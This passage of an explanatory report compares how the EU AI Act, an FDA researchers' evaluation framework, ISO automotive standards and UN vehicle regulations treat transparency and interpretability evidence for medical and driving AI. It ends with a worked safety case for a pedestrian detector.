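The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for medical AI do not apply yet. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 13*, high-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. A system's instructions for use must give its accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

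The article is much weaker on explanations of single outputs. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system produces no explanations could argue that this clause does not apply. The developer could help a hospital interpret a score of 0.8 by reporting that 60% of test patients with similar scores had the disease, but this would not explain why a particular patient scored 0.8. The article does not require evidence about internal representations.

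Another part of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. This right covers uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not medical devices as such.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 13 would therefore not apply if a private hospital bought a new copy of a system in 2029 that had been on the market unchanged since 2027.

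The Commission could also narrow the duty before it starts. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that developers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. Article 13 is among the articles the Commission can limit this way.

A separate proposal from the European Commission (2025) would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Most of the Act, including Article 13, does not apply directly to Section B products. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

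Cars are already in Section B, so Article 13 does not apply directly to a carmaker's pedestrian detector. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for vehicles.

### A framework from FDA researchers

FDA recommends testing heatmaps but does not prescribe a test. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes four criteria and a scorecard for reporting the results. All four authors work at FDA, but their framework is not agency guidance.

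| Criterion | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether explanations stay similar when the image changes slightly | Add noise or rotate the image, then compare the heatmaps |
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches expert knowledge | Measure overlap with the lesion |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Whether the explanation matches what the model relies on | Scramble the weights, or remove the highlighted features |
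| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps users | Compare users' accuracy or speed with and without it |

An explanation has to pass the first three tests before doctors spend time on the fourth. The framework doesn't set passing thresholds, because the right ones depend on the application.

Lago and colleagues applied the first three criteria to 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion at a known location. They compared two heatmap methods on a network that detects lesions. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the output, whereas Eigen CAM marks the dominant patterns in the feature maps. Ablation CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity. The heatmaps also changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. However, one of the rotations was large, at 50 degrees.

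Testing plausibility before fidelity could reject the explanations that matter most for safety. The researchers describe a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background because a flawed classifier relies on it. This heatmap is faithful but implausible, so it would fail the plausibility test and never be tested for fidelity. The order makes more sense for choosing a display for doctors, the paper's main concern, than for finding faults during development.

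The fidelity test also needs work. In one example, the researchers removed the most highlighted region of a mammogram. The prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. In a deletion test, the same result would count against the heatmap, because the model evidently did not need the highlighted region.

### Safety standards for cars

Carmakers commonly follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example from a broken sensor or a programming error. For software, it recommends that engineers inspect the code, check it against written requirements, and measure how many of its statements and branches their tests execute. The recommendations become stricter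 as the risk increases.

Inspection works poorly for the learned part of a neural network. The code consists mostly of multiplications and additions and performs nearly the same operations on every image. Running a pedestrian detector on a single photograph of an empty street could execute almost all of its code without testing whether it can recognise a pedestrian. ISO 26262 is still useful for finding programming errors and for handling faults such as a damaged memory chip that alters the weights.

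ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the system's intended function is not good enough. Abrecht and colleagues explain its chain of causes with a network that never saw a certain kind of stop sign in training:

1. The network has a functional insufficiency, meaning that it cannot recognise such signs.
2. The car meets one of these signs, which is the triggering condition.
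3. The network fails to recognise the sign. This is an output insufficiency.
4. The car does not stop, which is hazardous behaviour.

The fourth step does not always follow. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Developers who follow the standard must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and must keep monitoring the system once it is on the road.

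Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers should look for the cause of an error as well as the error itself. A network might miss a stop sign because the sign has a new design or because someone has stuck a confusing pattern on it. More images of the new design could solve the first problem but probably not the second. This is a good reason to measure what happens inside a network, although ISO 21448 does not require it.

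ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", can be published faster than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers data, safety requirements, testing and monitoring, and it calls for an assurance argument, which is much like a safety case. Developers can use internal measurements in that argument, but they can also choose other evidence.

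### United Nations rules on automated driving

United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, which include EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan. The United States does not use this approval system, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. An active system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Authorities review the manufacturer's safety documents, audit its safety processes, and test the car on tracks and roads. The assessors must be competent in both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so these voluntary standards influence a binding approval. The regulation requires clear information for the driver, such as whether the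 system is active, but does not require an explanation of each decision or measurement of what the network represents.

UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which calls for a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring on the road. They have scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. If it takes as long to enter into force as Regulation 157 did, about seven months after adoption, it would not be binding before January 2027.

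| Text | Binding in December 2026? | Transparency to users | Explanation of single outputs | Evidence about representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | No | Recommended | Optional, but test it if included | Not requested |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Not yet for medical devices | Required | Only "where applicable" | Not requested |
| Framework by Lago and colleagues | No, research paper | Through a scorecard | Tests explanations that a device provides | Indirectly, through fidelity |
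| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Not the main subject | Not required | Not required |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Not the main subject | Not required | Optional support |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Not the main subject | Optional support | Optional support |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, where countries apply it | Required | Not required | Not required |

There is no well-known case in which a regulator approved or rejected a medical device or a car because of an interpretability result, and none of these texts mentions one. Such a case could have gone unreported, since public summaries omit much of what companies submit, and FDA tells companies to leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of them.

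### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A developer can still include internal measurements in a safety case. In this invented example, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes half a second to react and then brakes hard. It needs about 21 metres to stop, so the detector has to find pedestrians from further away than that.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry city streets in daylight, the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians 25 metres ahead whose legs are hidden behind a parked car |
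| Argument | The detector misses fewer than 1% of fully visible pedestrians and does not need to see legs, so it should do about as well when the legs are hidden |
| Test evidence | It missed 12 of 3,000 fully visible pedestrians and none of 100 with hidden legs |
| Internal measurement | After engineers removed the concept vector for legs from the activations, it missed 15 of the same 3,000 fully visible pedestrians |

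The test evidence is strong for fully visible pedestrians. The detector missed 0.4% of them, and the 95% upper limit is about 0.65%. The evidence is too weak for pedestrians with hidden legs, because detecting all 100 of them in the test is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%. The developer would need to test about 300 without a miss to support the claim directly.

The internal measurement supports the part of the argument that the tests don't settle. If the detector relied heavily on legs, removing its representation of them should have caused many more than three misses. Under ISO 21448, the parked car is a triggering condition, and reliance on legs would be a functional insufficiency. Engineers can use the measurement to check for that insufficiency before the test data include enough parked cars. If misses had instead risen from 12 to 600, the engineers would have had a specific weakness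 to investigate.

This reasoning assumes that removing the vector removes everything the detector uses to recognise legs, which could easily be false. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, a nonlinear probe could still identify patients' sex after a similar removal. If the detector also kept some information about legs, it could still find fully visible pedestrians but miss people whose legs were actually hidden.

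To test the assumption, engineers can train a new nonlinear probe after the removal and check that it cannot find legs. They can also train a second detector to depend on legs and check that the same removal makes it miss many pedestrians. If the second detector still finds most of them, the result for the first detector is meaningless.

Even a perfect removal would not reproduce the situation on the street, because a parked car also changes the pedestrian's surroundings. The engineers could instead paste parked cars over the legs in the 3,000 test images. This would be closer to a real street and would not require access to the activations. The edited images might look unnatural, but the two methods rest on different assumptions, so agreement between their results would strengthen the argument.

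Neither method gives a miss rate for real pedestrians with hidden legs. To support the 1% claim directly, the developer would still need about 200 more of these pedestrians in the test set, with no misses. Collecting those images is probably easier than defending the internal measurement on its own.
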